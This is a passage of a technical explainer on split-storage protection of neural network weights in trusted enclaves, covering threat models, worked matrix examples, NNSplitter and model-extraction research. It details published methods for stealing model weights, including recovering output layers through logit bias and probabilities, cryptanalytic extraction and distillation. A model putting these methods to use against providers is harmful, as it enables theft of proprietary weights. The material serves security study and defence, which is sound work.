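# Protecting frontier model weights by keeping only some of them in a trusted enclave

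## What split storage is and whom it is meant to stop

Split storage is a method of protecting a neural network from theft. The owner keeps a small secret part of the network inside protected hardware and leaves the rest, altered or incomplete, on ordinary machines, which do most of the computing. Anyone who breaks into the ordinary machines should get only a model that does not work. Researchers developed the method mainly for models that companies ship to phones and other devices outside their control. Many papers call it TEE-shielded partition, after the trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, that holds the secret part.

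The same protection would be worth having for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The US research organisation RAND (2024) treats the theft of their weights as a possible threat to national security as well as a commercial loss. Frontier models are far larger than the models researchers designed split storage for, and they run in data centres that the models' owners control.

### Weights, GPUs and fine-tuning

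A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it computes. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) describes how an artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. A layer consists of many neurons. When they all take the same inputs, a computer can calculate the whole layer at once by multiplying the list of inputs (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). The results then go through a simple non-linear step, such as turning negative numbers into zeros, and become the inputs of the next layer.

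Almost all of the computation is matrix multiplication. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that the non-linear steps took only about 1.5 per cent of the computation when VGG16, an image classifier, ran on a single processor thread. Language models follow the same pattern, but they also multiply the pieces of a text with each other to relate each piece to the rest, and these multiplications use no learned numbers. Companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs) because GPUs can do many multiplications at once.

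A model's weights are the product of what a company has spent on training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights requires the data, methods and computing power that went into them, but a thief who already has them needs only the model's architecture (the plan of its layers) and enough hardware to run it. Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while technical know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

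Many models are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A company can fine-tune a public base model on private data and treat the result as its property. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the models they study in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* were made this way. This matters for split storage because a thief can download the same base model and compare it with the exposed part of the protected model.

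### Enclaves, and why early schemes split the model

An enclave is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, a model owner can expect three things from an enclave. Other software cannot interfere with the program inside. Nothing outside can read the data inside, which leave only in encrypted form. The owner can also check remotely which program the enclave is running.

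This check is called remote attestation. The enclave produces a digital signature over its own code, and a remote party verifies it with a public key from the hardware's manufacturer, as Tramèr and Boneh explain. A model owner can therefore withhold the secret weights from a machine until it has shown that its enclave contains the right program.

Enclaves differ in what they protect against. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a type that encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only for computation. Arm's TrustZone, the usual enclave technology on phones, blocks ordinary software from reaching certain regions of memory but does not enforce memory encryption, so it is more vulnerable to someone who attacks the chips physically.

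Running the whole model inside an enclave would be the simplest way to protect it, but early researchers had little enclave memory to work with. VanNostrand and colleagues had roughly 7 megabytes of protected memory for a program under OP-TEE, a widely used software system for TrustZone. Even MobileNet-v2, an image network for phones, needed 630 megabytes to run. The Intel enclaves that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 megabytes and slowed down badly when a program needed more.

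Speed was the other obstacle. Tramèr and Boneh found that an unprotected GPU had at least 50 times the throughput of an enclave running the same kind of network. Later papers repeat the figure in a slightly different form. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), for example, reports a slowdown of up to 50 times. The number comes from enclaves on ordinary processors (CPUs), so part of the gap is the difference in speed between a CPU and a GPU. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), a CPU enclave running a language model multiplies matrices more slowly than a GPU and loses further time managing protected memory and moving data.

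The answer was to split the model, so that the GPU does the heavy multiplications and the enclave handles the small operations and whatever must remain secret. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that run a model wholly inside an enclave, partly inside one, or entirely outside.

The figure of 50 is now a poor guide to what enclaves can do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, ran complete language models inside TrustZone on a board with a phone-type chip, including Llama-3-8B, whose compressed weights take up about 8 gigabytes. Their system loads and decrypts weights while earlier ones are in use, and it gives the enclave use of the chip's AI accelerator during a calculation. Compared with a similar set-up outside the enclave, the wait for the first piece of text grew by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent on average, depending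 on the model and the task, and generation after that slowed by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent. On data-centre hardware, confidential computing on GPUs extends the enclave to the accelerator. The original reason for splitting is therefore weaker, and proponents of a scheme that exposes most of a model now have to justify it against the option of exposing none.

### One layer, step by step

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how split storage works. Its true weights form a matrix W. Before deployment, the owner picks a correction S, a sparse matrix (almost all zeros) of the same size as W. The owner then puts W + S on the GPU and S in the enclave.

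| Matrix | Who holds it | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, the true weights | the owner | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| S, the correction | the enclave | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| W+S, the exposed copy | the GPU | (2, 6) | (0, 3) |

Suppose that the input to the layer is x = (1, 1). The calculation then runs as follows.

1. The enclave sends x to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies x by W+S. The first output is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 and the second is 1×6 + 1×3 = 9, so the GPU returns (2, 9).
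3. The enclave multiplies x by S. Only one entry of S differs from zero, and the result is (0, 5).
4. The enclave subtracts (0, 5) from (2, 9) and obtains (2, 4).

Multiplying x by the true weights gives the same answer, since 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 1×3 = 4. Matrix multiplication is linear, so x(W+S) equals xW + xS for every x, and subtracting xS always leaves xW. The enclave then applies the non-linear step to (2, 4) and prepares the next layer's input.

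The arrangement saves time because the enclave can skip the zeros in S. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. If S has 16,000 non-zero entries, the GPU performs 16.8 million multiplications for each input vector and the enclave performs 16,000, about a thousandth as many. An owner who cared only about secrecy would choose a correction full of random numbers, with no zeros. Zhou, Li and colleagues call that choice self-defeating because the enclave would have to do as much multiplying to remove the correction as the original layer required. Corrections therefore need some regular structure that lets the enclave remove them with less computation, but an attacker can look for that structure.

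An intruder on the GPU sees the matrix with the rows (2, 6) and (0, 3), in which three of the four entries are the true weights. Without the enclave, this matrix returns 9 where the model should return 4, and the error passes into the following layers. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme of this kind, in which the enclave stores the positions and original values of the altered weights and corrects the outputs.

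The corrected answer needs protection too. Anyone who saw both (2, 9) and (2, 4) could subtract them and learn something about S. Many schemes therefore also disguise what passes between the enclave and the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a common three-step pattern, which it calls mask, offload and restore. The enclave adds random numbers r to the input, the GPU multiplies the disguised input, and the enclave removes the effect of r from the result. Linearity makes this possible as well, since (x+r)W equals xW + rW and the enclave can work out rW in advance.

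Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom uses such masks to hide a user's data from the server that processes it. The server has all of the model's weights, so Slalom does not protect the model's owner from the server.

### Secrecy in storage and secrecy in use

Encryption protects a file only until someone decrypts it. A model's weights have to be decrypted whenever it runs, because a GPU without special protection computes on unencrypted numbers. Wang and colleagues point out this weakness in phone apps that encrypt their model files, where the readable weights appear in memory during use.

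*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of phone apps, recovered models from 18 of 29 apps by triggering the apps' machine-learning functions. A further search found 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection. Most of the decrypted models had no protection in memory, and some may have stayed there long after the app had finished with them.

Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who read the model that a device stores or loads from attackers who watch the model run. The second kind can try to learn about it from memory, from how work is divided between the enclave and the accelerator, or from other traces of the computation. Disk encryption does not stop an attacker who can read a running system's memory.

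To keep S secret in use, the enclave has to compute its own share of every protected layer and never release the numbers it uses to do so. If it instead sent S to the GPU at the start of each session, the GPU could restore the true weights and run at full speed. S would still be secret in storage, but an intruder already on the GPU would read it when it arrived.

This requirement determines how much split storage slows a model down. The GPU and the enclave pass work back and forth throughout the calculation, and a language model repeats the calculation for each token it generates. A scheme that keeps few weights secret can still be slow if it passes work between the two many times.

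RAND places the two forms of secrecy at different levels of its five-level security scale for AI companies, which runs from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). Level 2 includes full encryption of weights in storage and in transit. Level 4, which addresses the more routine operations of leading state-backed groups, adds confidential computing to protect weights in use.

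### Copying a model and rebuilding it

Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the systems that hold them. Model extraction means rebuilding a model's weights or behaviour from partial information about it, such as its answers. RAND lists 38 ways attackers could target model weights. Most involve reaching the stored weights through software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery or break-ins. Extraction and distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers) differ because both can work through the interface the company offers its customers.

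Split storage is meant to make a thief combine exfiltration with model extraction. It does little to stop an intruder from copying the weights on the ordinary machines, but that copy is meant to be insufficient without the weights in the enclave, so the thief has to use model extraction to make up for what is missing. The result is a surrogate model, an imitation of the protected one.

Zhou, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy on the task comes within a chosen margin of the original's, even if its weights differ. This standard is sensible because a thief wants a model that works. It is also demanding for the defender, because a scheme that hides its secret weights perfectly can still fail if other weights can do the same job.

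The fair comparison for any scheme is the black-box baseline, which is what an attacker can achieve using only the model's answers and public material. The partition schemes that Zhang and colleagues examined aim to push an attacker down to this level from the white-box position, in which the attacker sees every weight. Black-box theft typically takes tens of thousands of queries to the model and produces a less accurate copy than white-box theft, which usually takes a negligible number of queries. Zhang and colleagues treat a model that runs wholly inside an enclave and returns only its final answers as the best protection a split could achieve, though even those answers reveal some information about the model.

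### Three attackers

Most research on split storage assumes that a company has put its model on a phone, in a car or on a customer's own servers, and that the device's owner, who controls the machine, wants to copy the model. Saini and colleagues mention cases where there is good reason to deploy a model this way, such as firms that will not send confidential data to an outside provider, vehicles and robots that cannot wait for a distant server, and consumer devices with their own AI accelerators.

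The attacker is the device's owner. Zhou, Li and colleagues assume this attacker can record every number that passes between the enclave and the GPU, collect many differently disguised versions of the same weights, and query the model to gather a small amount of training data. The attacker also has unlimited time, and no security team is watching. The model's developer controls only the enclave, so the defence depends entirely on it.

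A different kind of attacker breaks into a company's inference servers, the machines that run a finished model for customers. The intruder may have come in through a software flaw or with an employee's stolen password, and may be able to read the memory of the servers and their GPUs until someone notices. The company owns the building, the network and the hardware, and can use all of them in defence, for example by watching for unusual traffic and limiting how much data leaves the servers. RAND notes that frontier models reach terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent.

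Split storage would be one of several layers of defense against this intruder. It would make a successful break-in less valuable, provided that the intruder can't reach a complete copy of the weights elsewhere, since even one copy of W would make it pointless to keep S secret. RAND warns of such leftover copies: backups, copies that a research team has made for its own use, and files that remain from training.

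Split storage does least to stop an insider with access to training systems. In the schemes that Zhang and colleagues criticise, the owner trains the complete model first and divides it afterwards. Until the division, all of the true weights are on training hardware, where they change with each round of training and engineers need to save, test and repair them. An employee who can copy the weights at that stage does not need the enclave's secret. The same employee may also know how the split works or have helped to choose it.

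The usual defences against insiders concern people and procedures. The experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND's level 3 is the first to address them. At that level, staff work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, several people must approve any full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still build on RAND's 2024 levels, and their companion scale for technical know-how also places formal insider-threat programmes at level 3.

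Evidence about one attacker does not necessarily apply to another. A scheme that fails against a phone's owner, who has months to study it, might still delay an intruder who has hours. In a company where hundreds of researchers can open the complete model, a scheme that protects a model on a phone may be useless.

### The argument in four premises

The case for split storage rests on four claims, and it needs all of them.

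1. The model fails without the secret part.
2. The exposed copy does not reveal the secret part.
3. Retraining cannot cheaply replace the secret part.
4. The enclave and its traffic with the GPU do not leak the secret part.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test, since a researcher can run the exposed copy alone and measure how badly it performs. It is not obviously true, because under split storage a thief can obtain nearly all the weights, and the few kept back must matter far more than their small share of the model. RAND considered the more ordinary case of a thief who steals only a fraction of a model. It judged that a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities, while it was unclear whether 1 per cent would be of any use.

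A scheme can satisfy premise 1 completely and still fail premise 2. In the worked example, the exposed copy gives a wrong answer because it has a single 6 where there should be a 1. The 6 doesn't look suspicious by itself, but it would stand out beside a public base model that had a 1, or something close to it, in the same place. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection more generally. They doubt the broadly held assumption among designers that an attacker learns little more from the exposed part than from the model's answers, when the attacker can also consult pre-trained models and datasets freely available online.

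Premise 3 is about how hard the secret weights are to replace, and it can become true or false without any change to the scheme. An attacker who cannot discover the secret weights may train substitutes for them, starting from an exposed copy that is already largely correct. How hard this is depends on how much data and computing power the attacker has. Zhou, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, both assume that the attacker has little data, typically less than 1 per cent of the amount in the original training set. That assumption is reasonable for a private individual with a phone, but much less safe for a state or a rival AI company, which are the thieves a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

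Most of the research takes the hardware half of premise 4 for granted. Saini and colleagues assume the enclave is a secure black box, with no physical attacks or side channels (unintended signals such as the timing of a computation). Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also leave side channels out of their studies. This is a normal way to isolate one problem, but it means that passing these tests is no evidence that the enclave itself is secure. Traffic to the GPU is a separate issue, because even an enclave with no accidental leaks has to send numbers there.

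## What a model's answers reveal without any of its weights

Even if the enclave is perfect, an attacker can still use the model as an ordinary customer and build an imitation from its answers. Splitting the weights can therefore protect at most the difference between the original model and that imitation. Where customers can already build a good imitation, hiding some of the weights protects little.

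### Three goals of extraction

How much a model's answers reveal depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a range of goals, three of which matter here: recovering the exact weights, matching the model's behaviour on every input, and performing well on a task.

Nobody can recover the exact weights of an ordinary neural network from its answers alone, because many different sets of weights give identical answers. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 3 and turn negative results into zero, and the next layer might multiply its output by 4. Changing those two weights to 6 and 2 leaves every answer the same. Neurons within a layer can also swap places without changing the answers. This ambiguity doesn't hinder an attacker, since each of these versions works as well as the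 original.

The hardest goal an attacker can reach is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. An easier goal, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, requires the copy to agree with the original only on a chosen kind of input, such as ordinary photographs. In both cases the copy must repeat the original's mistakes.

Task performance is the easiest of the three because the copy only needs to answer correctly. It can differ from the original wherever the original is wrong, and it can have a different architecture.

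A rival company or state that steals a frontier model mainly wants task performance, and has little reason to care whether the copy makes the same errors as the original. Fidelity is useful for what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, in which an attacker practises on a faithful copy to find inputs that fool the original or to learn whether particular records were in its training data.

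### From simple classifiers to small neural networks

Research on attacks of this kind began with models much simpler than neural networks. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cloud services that let customers train a model and charge others for its predictions. Their attacks exploited the precise confidence value that the services returned with each prediction.

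Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no classification, shows why. The model has one weight for each of the d numbers in its input x, plus a constant β, and its confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Anyone who knows x and p therefore has a linear equation in the unknown weights, and d + 1 such equations are normally enough to determine all d + 1 unknowns.

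Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then copied them by querying them. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognised digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one trained on census-type data took 1,485 queries. On BigML, copying two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Withholding the confidence values meant that copying took up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the original on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

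Neural networks are harder to recover because their non-linear steps prevent such a direct solution. Many use ReLU, a step that turns negative numbers into zeros. As the input to a ReLU network changes steadily, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly. The size of that change depends on the neuron's weights, so very precise outputs contain information about them. Jagielski and colleagues used this to recover networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

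*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the idea to deeper networks and started a line of research among cryptographers, who noticed that a neural network resembles a cipher. Both alternate linear and non-linear steps, and both contain secret numbers that an outsider tries to infer from inputs and outputs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attacks. The 2020 attack recovered a digit-recognition network of about 100,000 weights with roughly 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with 1.2 million weights and eight hidden layers, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the size of every weight and needed only its sign. In practice, attacks that started with only the model's answers stalled at about the third layer.

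The table compares the networks for which researchers have published recoveries. The weight counts for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from the layer sizes and include biases.

| Work | Hidden layers | Weights | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) | few | about 100,000 | raw scores, known architecture |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) | 8 of 256 neurons | 1.2 million | raw scores, known architecture, the size of every weight |
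| *Navigating the Deep* (2025) | 8 of 8 neurons | up to about 25,000 | raw scores, known architecture |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 6 of 16 neurons | about 14,000 | labels only, known architecture |
| Shen and colleagues (2026) | 2 of 64 neurons | about 55,000 | raw scores, unknown architecture |

Since 2020, attacks have come to need less information at the outset, but the networks they work on have hardly grown. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat", to make copies that gave the same label as the original on more than 98 per cent of random test inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovered the number and width of the layers in every network tested, without knowing either beforehand.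 *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar result for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives small networks of these types little protection.

Llama 65B, a public language model from 2023, has about 650,000 times as many weights as the network attacked in 2020. That attack used about 30 queries for each weight, and at the same rate Llama 65B would require about 2 trillion. This is probably an underestimate, because difficulty also rises with depth. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that some neurons in trained networks are almost always switched on. An attacker who sees only labels may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth to see such a neuron switch off, although the same paper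 offers a way to recover networks that contain them.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with only two layers resist any attack that uses only their answers. These networks output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, and the attacker must find that fraction by trial. With 30 neurons and inputs that take 256 possible values each, the attacker needs on the order of 256^10 queries, or about 10^24. The proof concerns networks built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that ordinary trained networks are safe, but it does mean that an efficient attack must rely on some property of its target.

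Most published attacks rely on high numerical precision, usually 64-bit arithmetic, to detect very small changes in the output. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) therefore concludes that these attacks do not apply to the larger image networks it studies, which compute with 16 bits. Production language models use 16 bits or fewer.

They also contain parts that a plain ReLU network lacks, most importantly attention, the step in which a language model relates the pieces of a text to each other. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a theoretical treatment of a simplified case, and describes it as having no immediate implications. In November 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* recovered one complete block of a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, up to the harmless ambiguities described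 above. The attacker knew the block's architecture and could query the block by itself. Customers of a commercial model cannot query a single block, because the model stacks dozens of them and accepts only text. Still, attention alone no longer prevents extraction, and anyone who relies on the complexity of Transformers for protection should expect further results.

### The output layer of production language models

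The last layer of a large language model is much easier to recover from its answers than the rest of the model. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. The last layer then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the model converts these scores into probabilities.

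The vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The model computes a score for every token from the few thousand numbers in its hidden state, so the scores cannot vary independently.

Suppose a miniature model has a single number g as its hidden state, a vocabulary of three tokens, and output weights of 2, −1 and 3. When g is 1, the scores are (2, −1, 3). When g is 2, they are (4, −2, 6). Each prompt's scores form a point in three-dimensional space, and all these points lie on one line. Anyone who sees the scores can tell that the hidden state has one dimension and can work out the proportions between the weights from the line's direction. The scale of the weights remains unknown, because doubling the weights and halving g would produce the same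 scores.

In the general case, g has h numbers, the vocabulary has l tokens, and the scores are z = Wg, where W is the l × h matrix of output weights. Every z lies in a space of at most h dimensions, however large l is, so W is called low-rank. Complete scores for enough different prompts reveal h, the model's width, and W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. That matrix corresponds to the unknown scale in the miniature.

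Carlini and colleagues first checked this on six public models, from GPT-2 to Llama 65B. For five of them, the measured width was off by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output layer |
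|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the output layers of ada and babbage with very small errors, and deleted the data afterwards. They only estimated the cost of doing the same for the other three models, so as not to endanger the weights.

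OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but a second group was working on the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) measured it at between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions, for under $1,000. They thought this was too high, because faulty outputs can only add dimensions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number active at a time.

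These were the first precise weights that anyone had extracted from a commercial language model through its customer interface, but they are a small part of the model. In the Llama family, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the output layer holds about 2 per cent of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 per cent in the 65-billion-parameter one. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because they are not linear, and expected no immediate practical consequences from the extraction of the last one. Finlayson and colleagues likewise doubted that knowing a model's width would help a competitor improve its own model.

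For split storage, this result means that the output layer is a poor choice of secret wherever customers can obtain detailed scores, because a thief can recover the layer from those scores without touching the enclave. The danger is greater when the remaining layers come from a public base model, a case that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues examined in 2021.

### How providers can limit what the answers reveal

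Two ordinary features of the interfaces made it possible to recover the output layer at this price. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using certain words. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use both features at once. They informed the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

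A provider has several options, and most of them take something away from honest customers:

- It can remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would recover complete scores without logit bias.
- It can refuse requests that combine logit bias with probabilities.
- It can add random noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or limit how many such requests a customer may send. Limits work badly against someone with many accounts.
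- It can change the model. A second output layer with a non-linear step in between would remove the weakness, but at the cost of a very large extra matrix.
- It can disguise the width by adding random dimensions that barely affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide in this way.

Hiding the probabilities while keeping logit bias mainly makes it more expensive to map the space of a model's possible outputs. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $400 to $2,700 with probabilities and $16,000 without. That would deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a company or a state. They also argued against preventing the mapping entirely, because the output space identifies a model like a signature, and customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly replaced the model they are paying for.

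These measures don't require an enclave, and they are still needed with one. They determine how high the black-box baseline is, so a company that spends heavily on hiding weights while its interface returns detailed scores has neglected the cheaper precaution of limiting those scores.

### Distillation

An attacker who wants only a capable model can use distillation, which doesn't require the original's weights. Distillation trains a second model, often called the student, to imitate the original, called the teacher. The student answers an input, and training adjusts its weights to bring that answer closer to the teacher's. Developers use the method legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

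The teacher's probabilities are especially useful because they show which things look alike. For a photograph that a human might label just "wolf", the teacher might give 70 per cent to "wolf", 25 per cent to "husky" and almost nothing to "teapot". Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log fₖ, where yₖ is the teacher's probability for class k and fₖ is the student's. A student can still learn from a language model that returns only text, by treating each token of that text as the correct next one.

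Jagielski and colleagues tried distillation on a strong image classifier with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images that outsiders could not obtain. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, and asked the classifier to label them. The original classifier had the right category among its first five guesses for 97.2 per cent of images. The better of two models trained on its answers for all 1.3 million images scored 94.3 per cent on the same measure, and the same network trained on ImageNet's own public labels scored 93.7 per cent. Training on the classifier's answers therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between the model trained on public labels and the original.

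The original's answers helped more when the attacker started with less public information. When the attacker used only a tenth of the images, those answers raised the student from 83.5 to 84.8 per cent, and a training technique that also used the unlabelled images raised it to 86.2 per cent.

On easier tasks the imitation came much closer. For photographs of house numbers, 4,000 queries produced a student with 97.1 per cent accuracy, against the original's 97.4. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the student reached 93.3 per cent and the original 95.8. However, the attacker had an unusual advantage in these two tests, because it had the original's training images and lacked only the labels.

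By the same numbers, an enclave that reduced a thief exactly to the black-box baseline would preserve a lead of about 3 percentage points for the ImageNet model and 0.3 for the house-number model. Even a perfect enclave would therefore gain the owner of the house-number model almost nothing.

Distillation transfers performance on the kinds of input the attacker asks about, but it does not reproduce the original model. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier under ideal conditions, with the same data, starting weights and order of training examples as the original. Tiny variations in GPU arithmetic were enough to make the results diverge. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images but only 65.7 per cent of random inputs. A distilled model may therefore look almost identical to the original in normal use and behave quite differently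 elsewhere, including in unusual situations that matter for safety.

These experiments concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. A frontier language model has a much wider range of abilities, and a student learns only from the answers the attacker collects, so answers about programming will teach it little about chemistry. The provider can also refuse dangerous requests, which makes the abilities those requests would reveal harder to copy. Someone who steals working weights gets all the abilities at once and can try to remove the refusals by further training. This difference is the best reason to protect the weights of a model that already answers questions from the public.

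Distillation requires a student model capable enough to learn from the answers, the computing power to train it, and a great many queries. A phone's owner can query the model on the device without anyone noticing, but a company that serves its model from its own data centre sees every request and can charge for it, slow it down or close the account. A frontier developer can therefore partly control the black-box baseline, whereas a company that ships its model to customers cannot.

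## Which weights count as critical, and what the exposed ones reveal

How close a scheme comes to the black-box baseline depends largely on which weights the owner keeps in the enclave. Designers call these the critical weights, but researchers use "critical" in two senses, and weights that are critical in one sense may not be in the other.

### Damage and irreplaceability

Weights may be critical because the model fails without them. A researcher can measure this by removing or altering the weights and recording how far the model's accuracy falls.

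Weights may also be critical because an attacker who has all the others cannot make up for their absence. This is harder to measure because the researcher has to attempt the attack. The researcher builds the best possible surrogate from the exposed weights and any public models and data a thief could obtain, then compares it with the black-box baseline.

Four accuracies make the difference precise:

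- V is the accuracy of the complete model.
- E is the accuracy of the exposed copy, run as it stands.
- S is the accuracy of the best surrogate an attacker can build with the exposed copy.
- B is the black-box baseline.

Damage is V − E. The attacker's gain from the exposed copy is S − B, and the secret weights are irreplaceable if this gain is close to zero. S cannot be lower than E, because the attacker can always use the exposed copy unchanged. If S is close to B, and B is far below V, then E must also be far below V, so removing irreplaceable weights causes damage whenever B is far below V. The reverse does not hold, since E can be as low as random guessing while S is almost as high as V.

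*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 90 per cent accurate. A thief who faces a fully enclosed model gets a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy, while one who can also use part of the model might reach 85 per cent. The exposed part would then give away 25 points of accuracy, which a test of damage would not reveal. According to the paper, an important group of weights may not be worth hiding if the attacker can easily train a replacement or find a good one in the public base model.

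Keeping only some weights in an enclave protects a model only if an attacker cannot replace those weights. Designers have tended to argue instead that removing them damages the model, which is simpler to demonstrate, but such damage is also very easy to cause.

### How NNSplitter ruins a model with a few hundred changes

NNSplitter, the scheme by Zhou and colleagues, searches for the smallest set of weight changes that makes a trained model useless. The enclaves it was designed for give programs only about 10 megabytes of memory, so the secret data must be small.

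NNSplitter first narrows the choice by value. It calculates a constant c, the average of the median weights of the model's layers, and considers a weight w only if it lies within a small distance ε of c:

|w − c| ≤ ε

For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, c was −0.0012 and ε was 0.00008. The candidates' original values are therefore almost identical, so the enclave can store c once instead of each value separately. Because c lies near the middle of the weight distribution, the candidates are spread over many layers.

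NNSplitter also restricts its damage to selected filters. A filter is a group of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output, and some filters affect the model's answers much more than others. A small controller network picks the filters in each layer. It learns which to pick through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), with a reward equal to minus the damaged model's accuracy.

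Within those filters, an optimiser looks for the changes ΔW that minimise

−L(W + ΔW) + λ‖ΔW‖₀

L is the model's error on its training data, so the first term gets smaller as the damage grows. ‖ΔW‖₀ is the number of changed weights, and λ sets the penalty for each change. The new values must also stay within 95 per cent of the original minimum and maximum, so that none stands out by its size.

The controller and the optimiser alternate until the accuracy stops falling. The owner then puts the altered model in ordinary memory, and the positions of the altered weights and c in the enclave. For 300 altered weights, the enclave stores 301 numbers. When the model runs, the enclave corrects only the output channels corrupted by the alterations.

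The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. The last column gives the results when Zhou and colleagues altered the same number of randomly chosen weights.

| Model | Weights | Altered weights | Original accuracy | Exposed copy | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 28.15 million | 876 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 275 | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
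| MobileNet-v2 | 2.24 million | 835 | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% |

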